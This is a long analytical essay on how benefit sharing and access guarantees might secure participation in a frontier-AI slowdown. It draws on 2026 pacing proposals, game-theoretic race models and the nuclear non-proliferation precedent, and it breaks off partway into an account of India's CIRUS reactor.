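# Benefit sharing and access guarantees to secure participation in an AI slowdown

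## Why those who are behind might refuse a slowdown, and what they could be offered

Benefit sharing means giving other countries or firms part of what artificial intelligence yields, as resources, access to models or money. An access guarantee is a narrower promise that a party will keep receiving specified models, chips or services as long as it complies with an agreement. People who work on development have mostly argued for such transfers on grounds of fairness, but those ahead in AI could also offer them to get others to accept a slowdown of frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a slowdown is an agreed limit on how fast their capabilities advance. A slowdown can include a full halt, though the best-known proposals of 2026 do not.

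A slowdown needs more than the leader's consent. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wrote in a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations that a meaningful slowdown would take "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries", all stopping under the same conditions and all able to verify that the others had stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Every lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but a lab that slows down alone loses its place, and somebody else builds the dangerous system anyway.

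Not everyone accepts that this rules out going first. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause in which one company stops its frontier training, moves the staff to products and to alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), and starts training again if nobody follows. A company would lose much less by going first this way. That doesn't explain why the others would follow, and Irving grants that the company would have to rely on ambiguous evidence, which companies tend not to act on, to judge whether they were following.

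A state or firm without the best models, a non-leading party, can gain ground without giving anything up by staying out while others hold back, whereas joining may keep it behind. How likely joining is to keep it behind depends on what the agreement limits. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) lists capability thresholds, the allocation of computing power and the split between research and deployment as possible limits on which the industry has not settled.

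Whether an agreement caps capability or slows progress matters a lot to whoever is second. Under a cap, a follower three months behind reaches the limit three months after the leader, and the leader loses its lead. If the agreement instead halves everyone's rate of progress, the follower stays second and takes six months to make the progress it would have made in three.

Those who are behind have some reason to expect that a slowdown would lock in the current ranking. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the most prominent advocate of slowing down, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic said the task for the United States and its allies was largely to avoid squandering their advantage or making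 it easier for China to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Amodei's company is currently winning the race and is preparing to sell shares to the public. None of this makes the safety argument wrong, and followers also gain if fewer systems run out of control. But a party will join a slowdown and stay in it only while it expects to do better inside than outside, and a shared reduction in risk may not be enough if the agreement also preserves the leader's advantage.

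### Four kinds of party behind the frontier

China is the close rival and the most important case for the argument. It has its own laboratories and frontier programme, so by joining it would give up a real chance at the lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that a very large American advantage might make Beijing think it is running out of time to act, and cites a 2025 analysis which warned that Chinese leaders could then move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort. If that is right, the United States risks more than a lost commercial edge without an agreement, and a bargain with China is worth more than it first appears. Bauschard also asks what it means to lead, since one country may have the best model while another has more robots and more AI at work in its factories. A government that thinks this way might care less about access to an American model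 than about chips, or about assurance that nobody is using the slowdown to get further ahead, and cash seems the least promising offer.

Middle powers have computing power or talent, but no frontier model. In January 2025, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counted the United States and China as the main frontier states and named France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as places whose companies might join them. The main concern for these countries is dependence. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* lists fear of dependency among the motives that drive states to race.

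In 2026, Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely offline for several weeks to comply with export controls (Fortune, 2026). A ministry that had built services on those models would have learned that access at another government's discretion is unreliable. A middle power will therefore probably want either some AI capacity of its own or a vote in whatever body decides who gets cut off.

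Low- and middle-income countries can't break out, meaning leave or cheat on an agreement in order to quickly build what it restricts. But a slowdown would delay the cures, teaching and growth that AI could bring them. Dennis and colleagues note that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty and that only 17% of the targets under the UN's Sustainable Development Goals are on track to be met by 2030. (They follow the World Bank's definition of low- and middle-income countries, which goes up to a national income of $14,005 a head and so includes China; here the term excludes China.) Electricity and internet connections, cheap use of existing models, and money would help these countries.

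There are at least two reasons to offer benefits to countries that can't build advanced AI in return for their consent to a slowdown. The Toda Peace Institute, criticising Amodei's preference for a coalition of democracies, argues that a system that shuts out large parts of the world will struggle to achieve either legitimacy or verification, meaning the parties' means of checking on one another. Also, a developer that wants to escape the rules could try to put its data centres in any country outside the agreement.

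Trailing firms, many of them in the leader's own country, may also refuse a slowdown. A state can compel its firms by law, so their refusal is a smaller obstacle in principle, but no existing law compels them to slow down. Leicht and Singer warn that if even one major developer defects from an industry consensus, the world faces almost as much risk as before. The trailing firms have commercial motives and want a chance to catch up, or at least to go on selling. Some of their staff are willing to slow down. According to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development*, employees of xAI, Mistral AI and Hugging Face signed a statement on pacing in July alongside employees of the leading firms, though their signatures don't bind their employers.

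### Resources, access and proceeds

The GovAI report defines benefit sharing as any effort to help people in other countries gain access to AI's economic or social benefits, or gain it sooner, and it groups these efforts by what is transferred. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a shorter account by three of the report's contributors, Clare, Manning and Dennis, gives examples of each type.

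Sharing resources means giving others the computing power, data, trained people and knowledge of how to train models that AI development requires. Governments could pool compute, much as European states pool money for particle physics at CERN. Sharing access means letting others use finished systems, for instance by charging less for them in poorer countries. Sharing proceeds means passing on money. One proposal is an "AI Growth Bond", a fund that would buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends internationally.

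Compute, access to models and money would each work differently in a bargain over restraint. An ambitious state wants compute most, but it would also need compute to break out of the agreement. Clare and colleagues list slower progress at the frontier as a possible drawback of moving key resources around. That would hardly be a drawback under an agreed slowdown, though what the recipient does with the chips would still be a concern. If a company sells access over the internet, the giver can switch it off. An open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, also counts as shared access in the GovAI scheme, but nobody can take it back, so it can't reward good behaviour for long. Money is the most flexible option for the recipient and the least dangerous to everyone else, but it does little for a country that wants to build its own systems.

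The report's distinction between three motives for sharing is more important here. Two are more or less altruistic: helping poor countries grow, and helping countries shape their own technology. The third is strategic. A leading state shares to gain something, such as markets, allies, or compliance with safety rules. Dennis and colleagues say that sharing could draw states into cooperation "by tying access to benefits to compliance with safety protocols". The shorter account adds that sharing could calm a race by reducing how much the parties think they would lose if they fell behind.

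Programmes designed to share benefits fairly and those designed to secure a commitment allocate benefits on different grounds, though both may put the same data centre in the same city. A fair programme directs benefits to where need is greatest and requires little in return. A programme designed to secure a commitment directs them to whoever could do the most damage by refusing, and its size has to match what that party would gain outside the agreement, which may have nothing to do with need. China would therefore receive a great deal and Malawi very little. These benefits also have to be revocable, or recipients would have no reason from the programme to keep complying after the first delivery.

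A giver that can withdraw a benefit can use that power to pressure the recipient. Dennis and colleagues count coercion among five problems with benefit sharing, and observe that it may look bad to those who care about self-determination and good to those with geopolitical aims. For a middle power, the risk of coercion may be the whole objection. The other four problems are that markets may spread the benefits anyway, that wider access may spread dangerous capabilities, that companies and states may not want to give anything up, and that rivalry between the leading states may get in the way. The last two look like the binding constraints in 2026.

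### What the proposals of 2026 offer

The July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier" had 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies in the version that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and nearly 1,400 by mid-September. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it did not ask anyone to slow down. Those tools would be useful to every party, since nobody will hold back on trust alone. The statement proposes no terms for taking part in a slowdown, which is natural in a call for preparation.

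Amodei's September essay goes further. It defines pacing as making sure companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm this, and says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. It proposes three steps. In the first, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has; Anthropic committed to this immediately. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. In the third, the United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".

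The heads of rival companies welcomed it within hours, though such praise is easy to give. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose AI company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right", and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed the same day.

Amodei's essay set conditions for China. The central one, quoted in Shultz (2026), *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, is that any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that US companies hold over authoritarian regimes. To protect that lead, Amodei recommends refusing to sell China AI chips or the equipment to make them, and cracking down on unauthorised distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. As an offer to a rival, this is hard to accept, because America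 would slow down only while it stayed ahead and would meanwhile try to stop the rival from catching up. The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the calls for pacing as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer think this response reflects present geopolitics, above all hostility to any containment of China's economy, and may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

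Washington was no keener. Four days before the essay came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The administration instead produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six American AI companies signed on 29 September. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is not a slowdown agreement, and it has no foreign party to compensate.

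The closest thing to an offer is the dialogue between the United States and China. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments announced talks on AI and a hotline for reporting incidents. Within days, The Star reported in *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) that the president had turned down calls for joint safety work. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, and Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke afterwards of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants the US government to use the dialogue to write common guidelines and prepare verification measures. Such a channel gives China information and a voice, but it gives nothing to the middle powers or poorer countries, and it involves no chips,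 models or money.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, did not change the terms. It is mostly an outline for American legislation, and it restates the third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". An essay Amodei published in June offered allies a little more. According to Fudan University's summary, the United States and its partners would share critical supply-chain resources while tightening controls on chips. This is a form of benefit sharing, but it is limited to allies and rewards them for joining one side of the race.

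### The size of the gap

An American slowdown may be able to last only as long as the American lead. The usual public measure of that lead is the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate the gap at about three months as of 3 December. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI had estimated a gap of six to seven months in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

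In his September essay, Amodei hopes for "even an extra year or two" to work on alignment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks many years are necessary. In the sequel, Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates from modelling that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. If Chinese laboratories kept their pace, this measure alone would use up most of a three-month lead.

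This measure is rough. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so the true lead may be longer, though Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. Followers that learn from the leader's outputs would also slow somewhat when the leader does. Still, the estimates of three and seven months would have to be far off for the true lead to be two years.

The two remaining ways to get more time are to lengthen the lead by holding China back and to get China to slow down as well. Only the second requires working out what to offer. Amodei relies mainly on holding China back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei's second essay backs three bills for this purpose (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), and agrees that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Lifland would start by seeking a mutual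 slowdown. The United States would pause its AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal such as *AI 2040: Plan A*. If China seemed determined to race regardless, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China by other means.

A guarantee of access to the best American model is worth roughly the difference between that model and what a country can download for free. With open models three months behind, that difference is modest for most uses, and it would shrink if the frontier slowed while open models kept improving. Open models don't reduce the value of an offer of chips in the same way, because a downloaded model still needs hardware to run on.

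## When sharing technology can buy restraint

When a leader offers a follower chips, models or money for holding back, the follower will compare the offer with what it could get by racing. Suppose that whoever first builds the most powerful systems wins a prize worth V. The follower has a probability p of winning it, racing costs c, and its racing adds expected losses of d from accidents. The leader promises a benefit B, and the follower puts the probability of actually receiving it at q. The follower gains by joining if

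q × B > p × V − c − d

This inequality is the joining condition. The staying condition is that the same inequality holds at every later date, using the values at that date. B then counts only future benefits, because the follower keeps what it has already received even if it stops complying.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the prize is worth 100, the follower has a 10% chance of winning it, racing costs 4, and the added disaster losses come to 2. Racing is then worth 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 to the follower. The leader promises a benefit of 8 for joining the slowdown. If the follower thinks there is a 50% chance the leader will keep its word, the promise is worth 4 and the follower is indifferent between joining and racing. At 90%, the promise is worth 7.2 and the follower joins. For the promise to be worth 7.2 at 50%, the leader would have to offer 14.4.

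Now suppose the benefit is access to chips or models, and that this access raises the follower's chance of winning to 20%. Racing is then worth 20 − 4 − 2 = 14, so the follower leaves, since the promise is worth at most 8 even if it is certain. If the follower thinks the promise is only 90% likely to be kept, leaving is better once its chance of winning exceeds 13.2%. The leader could promise more, but more of the same access would raise the follower's chance of winning again.

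The probability q is hard to raise because a leader has the least reason to keep its promise once it has won. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) gives the hypothetical example of China promising to let Western states develop their own transformative systems even if China develops one first. It's not obvious what would hold China to that promise afterwards, and an American promise to China has the same weakness.

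### Paying in knowledge

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary working paper, look for a bargain that the leader would want to keep. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the bargain resembles that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states forgo nuclear weapons and get help with civilian nuclear power. (The body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons also attracts members by supporting peaceful chemistry, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, point out.)

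The model has two states, each holding some whole number of units of AI knowledge, and the leader starts some units ahead. In every period each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research produces a new unit with a fixed probability, and with another fixed probability it causes a failure that hurts both states. The leader gets the full value of a unit that only it has, while a unit that both have is worth half as much to each. One of the units still to be discovered is transformative AI, but neither state knows which, and each new discovery has the same chance of being it. Once a state reaches transformative AI, it receives a payoff in every later period, the other state takes a loss in each of those periods, and neither makes any more decisions.

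If the states ignore each other's past behaviour, they race, though in some cases the laggard drops out once it is far enough behind. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older unit, so the gap never changes. The exception is the last discovery, transformative AI, which the leader keeps. If the leader fails to hand over a unit it owes, or the laggard does any research, both return to racing permanently.

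The laggard gives up its chance of finishing first and gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. The leader is certain to finish first. Both also have fewer failures, because only the leader is trying new things and it has already tested what it shares.

When the leader shares technology, the laggard never falls further behind, so its threat to resume racing stays strong and the leader has a reason to keep sharing. With cash, a laggard that gets a lump sum can take the money and race anyway. If the leader makes regular payments instead, the gap widens as it continues its research, and the laggard may fall so far behind that the leader can stop paying without starting a race. The laggard expects this and would defect shortly before that point, so the leader would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so neither side signs. *The IAEA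 Solution* therefore concludes that sharing technology can work where the leader can't credibly promise to keep paying. This happens when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off. In some other cases, only cash works.

In the inequalities, sharing knowledge raises q by keeping p from falling. This makes the scheme attractive, but it also means the laggard will always be tempted to break out.

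Stafford and Trager mention in a footnote that the leader could instead let the laggard use its systems through an interface, without revealing how they work, but they don't model this. Such access seems closer to giving cash than to sharing knowledge, since a laggard that learns nothing about building models will keep falling behind, and the deal could break down in the same way. The exception is a model good enough to speed up the laggard's own AI research, which brings back the problem of the follower whose chance goes from 10% to 20%.

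### When the gap is too small or too large

Stafford and Trager find that a bargain is easiest when the laggard is hopelessly behind, but only when ordinary AI advances are worth fairly little, for instance compared with the expected losses from failures. When advances are worth more, the laggard would do research however far behind it was, and the bargain may need a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In their worked example, both sides cooperate if the gap is two units. At one unit, the laggard prefers to race because it might win. At three or more, the leader stops sharing because it is likely to win anyway.

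Higher stakes can help sustain a sharing agreement. When Stafford and Trager reduce the per-period loss for coming second from 4 to 1, the leader reneges at every gap. It was sharing partly because it feared losing a race, and with less to lose it prefers to risk one.

The model's units have no calendar meaning, so China's lag of about three months could correspond to one unit or to three. The model does suggest that a leader should offer to share before its lead gets very long. If a government first spends years extending its lead, as export controls aim to do, it may no longer have much reason to keep a promise to share, and its rival will know this.

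The bargain doesn't need perfect monitoring. In one extension of the model, the laggard can research in secret, but making much use of what it finds would reveal the cheating, as would a failure. For some parameter values, the laggard still has no incentive to cheat, for instance if transformative AI is probably many periods away or failures are very harmful. In another extension, the laggard can't observe the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over one unit on a fixed schedule and the laggard only has to check that it arrives. Such a deal can collapse by bad luck, because a leader that has made no discoveries for a while may have nothing left to give, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating. Each extension limits only one side's ability to monitor the other, so a deal might not survive if both sides had this problem.

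If ordinary AI advances are valuable enough, at least one side will want to defect whatever the gap. Given how much money there already is in AI, this could well be the case in practice.

For a slowdown, though, the main limitation is that the bargain restrains only the laggard and leaves the leader going at full speed. If the leader also slowed down, it would make fewer discoveries and so owe fewer transfers. To keep up the transfers, it would have to give away part of its lead.

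### Restraint on both sides

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a case in which the leader does give up its lead. Two firms choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge improves at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the better system is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. In the cooperative equilibrium, the follower races until it has caught up. The leader waits for it, if the leader isn't too far beyond what is safe, and after that both advance only as fast as safety knowledge does.

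This model includes no payments, but the leader's sacrifice may be worth more than any transfer of chips. Amodei proposes the opposite arrangement, in which America slows only as far as its lead allows.

If racing carries little risk, firms can't sustain such restraint, and if the risk is high, racing no matter what stops being an equilibrium. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this middle range, a leader facing a rival that always races gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down for a while, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. That loss of about 1.5% is enough to stop it from slowing down first, so a modest side payment, or just a believable signal, might change its decision. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China,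 though they interpret the players as firms.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, looks at the staying condition when two countries have both paused. In the paper's illustrative example, each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from a secret breakout that the other side doesn't answer in time. If the other side does catch it in time, the cheater falls back to the open race. A successful breakout therefore gains it 0.7 over complying, while detection takes away 2.2 of the 3.2, so a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating not worthwhile. (That is a statement about incentives. If a country broke out anyway, it would succeed about two times out of three.)

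Deterrence gets harder as the pause goes on. Both countries keep installing chips, so a cheater would reach the frozen frontier sooner and inspectors would have less time to catch it. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months after two years. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating, and after month 18.9 deterring cheating would require more than that. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8.

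Gan also considers a follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader. It catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for at the example's prices. This is a concern for any plan to offer chips in exchange for restraint. The exact figures are unreliable, since Gan had no evidence from which to set the national payoffs. But it seems right that a leader that gives a follower compute also leaves inspectors less time.

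### Does a smaller gap make a race safer?

If a bargain breaks down after the leader has shared a lot of technology, the two sides will race with a smaller gap between them. Modellers disagree on whether that is worse than racing with a large gap.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) finds that a closer race is more dangerous, at least when every team knows every other team's capability. In the model, each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 minus the enmity between the teams.

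If the leader is ahead by D and chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under s − D, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − enmity). The second team does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than D divided by enmity, so the leader cuts its safety to that level to stay in front. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.6 gives a 40% chance of disaster. If the leader gives away half its lead by sharing technology, that chance rises to 70%.

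Armstrong and colleagues also recommend sharing technology as one way to reduce enmity. In the same example, if sharing cut enmity to 0.5 while halving the lead, the chance of disaster would return to 40%. So the effect depends on whether rivals become friendlier as quickly as they become more equal. A chip deal alone seems unlikely to make Washington and Beijing friendlier that quickly.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) get a mixed answer because states in their model can wait to deploy. Deploying the most capable technology a state can build carries a high risk of disaster, and deploying something less capable carries a lower one. A laggard that badly wants to win, and has a decent chance of winning with its cruder technology, will deploy the most capable version it can build. If it catches up, it can deploy equally capable technology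 at lower risk, so closing the gap makes the race safer. If enmity between the states is moderate or the laggard's technology is weak, the laggard waits while it is behind, and closing the gap makes the race more dangerous.

China looks more like the bitter and capable laggard, so this model somewhat supports sharing technology with it, whereas the Armstrong model does so only if enmity falls. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading their results as general advice to close or widen gaps, and prefer institutions that reduce enmity.

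Even sharing safety research can backfire in their model. In one example with low enmity, both states can hold off while the most powerful version available to them carries a disaster risk above roughly 20% per attempt. Below about 17%, both always deploy it. A safety advance that cuts the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Larger advances help, and smaller ones are more likely to help when enmity is high, because states may deploy anyway.

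### Free riders and side payments

With more than two parties, some can leave the restraint to others. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in environmental treaties. As Gan summarises Barrett's 2003 account, such treaties work when their terms make participation and compliance self-enforcing, meaning that each country does better by joining and complying even though no world government compels it to.

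In another example with invented numbers, ten countries can each restrain themselves at a cost of 3.5, and each country's restraint gives all ten a benefit of 1. If all ten take part, each gets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. But a country that quits while the others carry on gets 9, so countries keep quitting until only four remain. Each of the four gets only 0.5, but none leaves, because the other three would then lose money and give up too. The six outsiders get 4 each without restraining themselves.

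The four members could pay a fifth country to join. Joining would cut that country's payoff from 4 to 1.5, so it would need a side payment of at least 2.5. The four can afford this because the fifth country's restraint brings them 4 in total. But the treaty would then hold even if any one of the original members left, and a member that leaves gets 4, far more than it gets by staying and paying its share. The side payment therefore gives the recruit a reason to join but weakens the payers' incentive to stay, so they need some other reason to remain. The fur seal and ozone treaties supplied such reasons in different ways.

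Frontier AI differs from this in at least two ways. If one major developer outside the agreement can undo most of its benefit, as Leicht and Singer argue, the smallest useful coalition includes every party at the frontier. Nobody at the frontier could free ride for long, because the others would stop complying once they noticed. But each party can demand a lot in return for signing, and each is still tempted by what it could gain from breaking out, whereas a country that goes on polluting has no such prize to win. Ordinary free riding is more of a problem among countries far behind, which would enjoy a safer world even if they didn't help with monitoring or refuse to host a runaway developer's data centres. Gan, citing older work on cooperation between states, notes that agreements are easier when there are few players and the shared stake is large, and a pause between two leading powers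 would meet both conditions.

### Where the assumptions fit AI badly

Stafford and Trager's bargain requires the leader to be able to share one technology while withholding another. Nuclear reactors and bombs overlap, but they are at least distinguishable. A general-purpose AI model that is good at office work may also be good at AI research. In Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard's chance of making a discovery doesn't depend on how much it knows, so sharing knowledge with it never speeds up its research. Gan instead assumes that better AI models speed up research, which seems much closer to the situation in 2026.

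Followers also learn a lot without anybody's permission. Gan's calibration implies that a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas leaking out. This figure comes from the model and nobody has measured it, but if it is roughly right, the leader has much less to offer than Stafford and Trager assume. What the leader can offer is also hard to quantify. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) objects to treating knowledge as an amount that one party hands to another, because what a recipient gets from it depends on how well it can interpret the evidence. For example, a Chinese laboratory would get far more out of a training recipe than a ministry in a country with no AI industry.

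Most of these models assume that the race ends when one side wins a single prize. AI may have no such endpoint, and a country that comes second in AI models could still come first in robots. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small performance lead brings a much larger chance of victory. If a lead in AI turns out to be less decisive than that, V is smaller, and smaller benefits are enough to secure restraint.

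In the basic versions of the models, rivals can also see each other's positions, whereas companies keep their best AI systems private for months. Fudenberg and Koh show that such a delay can make restraint impossible to sustain, because a firm can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. But openness also carries risks. In the Armstrong model, the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. On balance, they find public information safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive.

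Finally, each state in these models is a single actor. Stafford and Trager allow for research by private firms, but only if the government can control who gets access to it. The American government can block a sale of chips, but it would find it much harder to order Anthropic or OpenAI to hand over their methods on a schedule for ten years. A Chinese negotiator estimating q would have to guess how several American companies and at least two future administrations would behave.

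## The nuclear bargain, from Atoms for Peace to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The precedent usually cited for exchanging technology for restraint is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. On the common account, countries without nuclear weapons agreed never to build them, and in return the countries that had them promised to share civilian nuclear technology and work towards disarmament. About 190 countries belong to the treaty, and only nine countries in the world have nuclear weapons, so the arrangement has at least not collapsed. Scholars disagree about how much of that restraint resulted from sharing technology.

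### From international ownership to assistance

The first American plan for controlling nuclear technology came in March 1946, when a committee led by two officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries could do for themselves only what the committee considered safe, such as medical research. The committee didn't trust inspection alone because weapons and peaceful energy depend on "the same industry and same technology" (quoted in Miller 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*). An inspector at a national plant would have had to guess what its owners meant to do with it. Under the proposed authority, a country would have broken the rules by having such a plant at all, whatever its purpose.

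Bernard Baruch, the financier who took the plan to the United Nations that June, added that no country could veto the punishment of violators and that the United States would give up its bombs only once controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. The American offer required it to stop its own bomb project and admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the deadlock continued. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Amodei's proposal that America slow down only as far as its lead allows would put China in a similar position, but without Baruch's offer of eventual equality.

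By 1953 Britain had the bomb too, and secrecy was no longer much use. In a speech to the UN General Assembly that December, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, to an international agency. The agency would distribute it for electricity, farming and medicine. Eisenhower also hoped that this would shrink the stocks available for bombs. The policy took its name, Atoms for Peace, from the speech.

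The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and check that nobody diverted it to military use. For decades it handled very little nuclear material, because suppliers preferred to deal with recipients directly. Davenport (2022), in *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon*, mentions the agency's work on food supply and public health alongside its investigations in Iraq and North Korea. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, says it's unclear which of the agency's aims should come first, and that the conflict between them sometimes slows the adoption of better inspection tools. An AI agency that both distributed benefits and policed the rules could have the same problem.

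Recipients under Atoms for Peace gave up very little. They promised to use a particular reactor or shipment peacefully, and many accepted inspections of it, but they could still build a bomb with other equipment. A general promise not to build one came only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Who gives what under the treaty

The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty. These are the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear state.

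| Article | Who gives | What they give |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | A promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear states make them |
| II | Non-nuclear states | A promise not to make or acquire them |
| III | Non-nuclear states, and all exporters | Non-nuclear states accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, and exporters supply them only under safeguards |
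| IV | All parties, chiefly those with the technology | Respect for every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and help in exchanging equipment, materials and knowledge |
| VI | All parties, chiefly the nuclear-weapon states | Negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament |
| X | All parties | Acceptance that any party may leave on three months' notice, if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests |

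Articles II and III are far more precise than IV and VI. An inspector can count fuel rods, but Article IV doesn't say how many reactors a country should get, when, or at what price, and Article VI sets no date for disarmament. Non-nuclear states therefore accepted verifiable obligations in return for promises that nobody could show had been broken. Article I required little change from the nuclear powers, since they had few plans to transfer their weapons to other states.

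Under the treaty's withdrawal clause, a member could accept help for decades, train its engineers, and then leave with three months' notice and build a bomb. Nothing in the treaty obliges it to give back what it has received. The best open-weight AI models also trail the best closed ones by about three months, so the same clause in an AI agreement might give very little useful warning.

Article X also limited the treaty's first term to 25 years. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, so the non-nuclear states could no longer threaten as a group not to renew it. A party that is behind in AI would have good reason to insist on a fixed term, particularly if the leader's promises are as vague as those in Article VI.

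Historians have come to doubt that the exchange of technology for restraint was really a bargain. In one of the archival studies discussed in *Forum on "The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime"* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), Dane Swango concludes that the United States conceded little by accepting Article IV, because it was already giving nuclear assistance and continued to choose recipients according to its broader interests. Assistance that states would have received anyway does not help meet the joining condition.

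The pattern of aid supports the same conclusion. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) used more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements to test why suppliers help particular countries, and found very little support for an explanation based on norms and non-proliferation. If suppliers had been giving aid in exchange for restraint, restraint should have helped predict which countries received it.

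### How a Canadian reactor helped India to the bomb

India shows how badly assistance can go wrong. In 1956, before the IAEA existed, Canada agreed to give India a 40-megawatt research reactor. The United States sold India the heavy water the reactor needed to sustain a chain reaction, and the reactor became known as CIRUS, for Canada, India and the United States. India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, but nobody had the right to inspect it.

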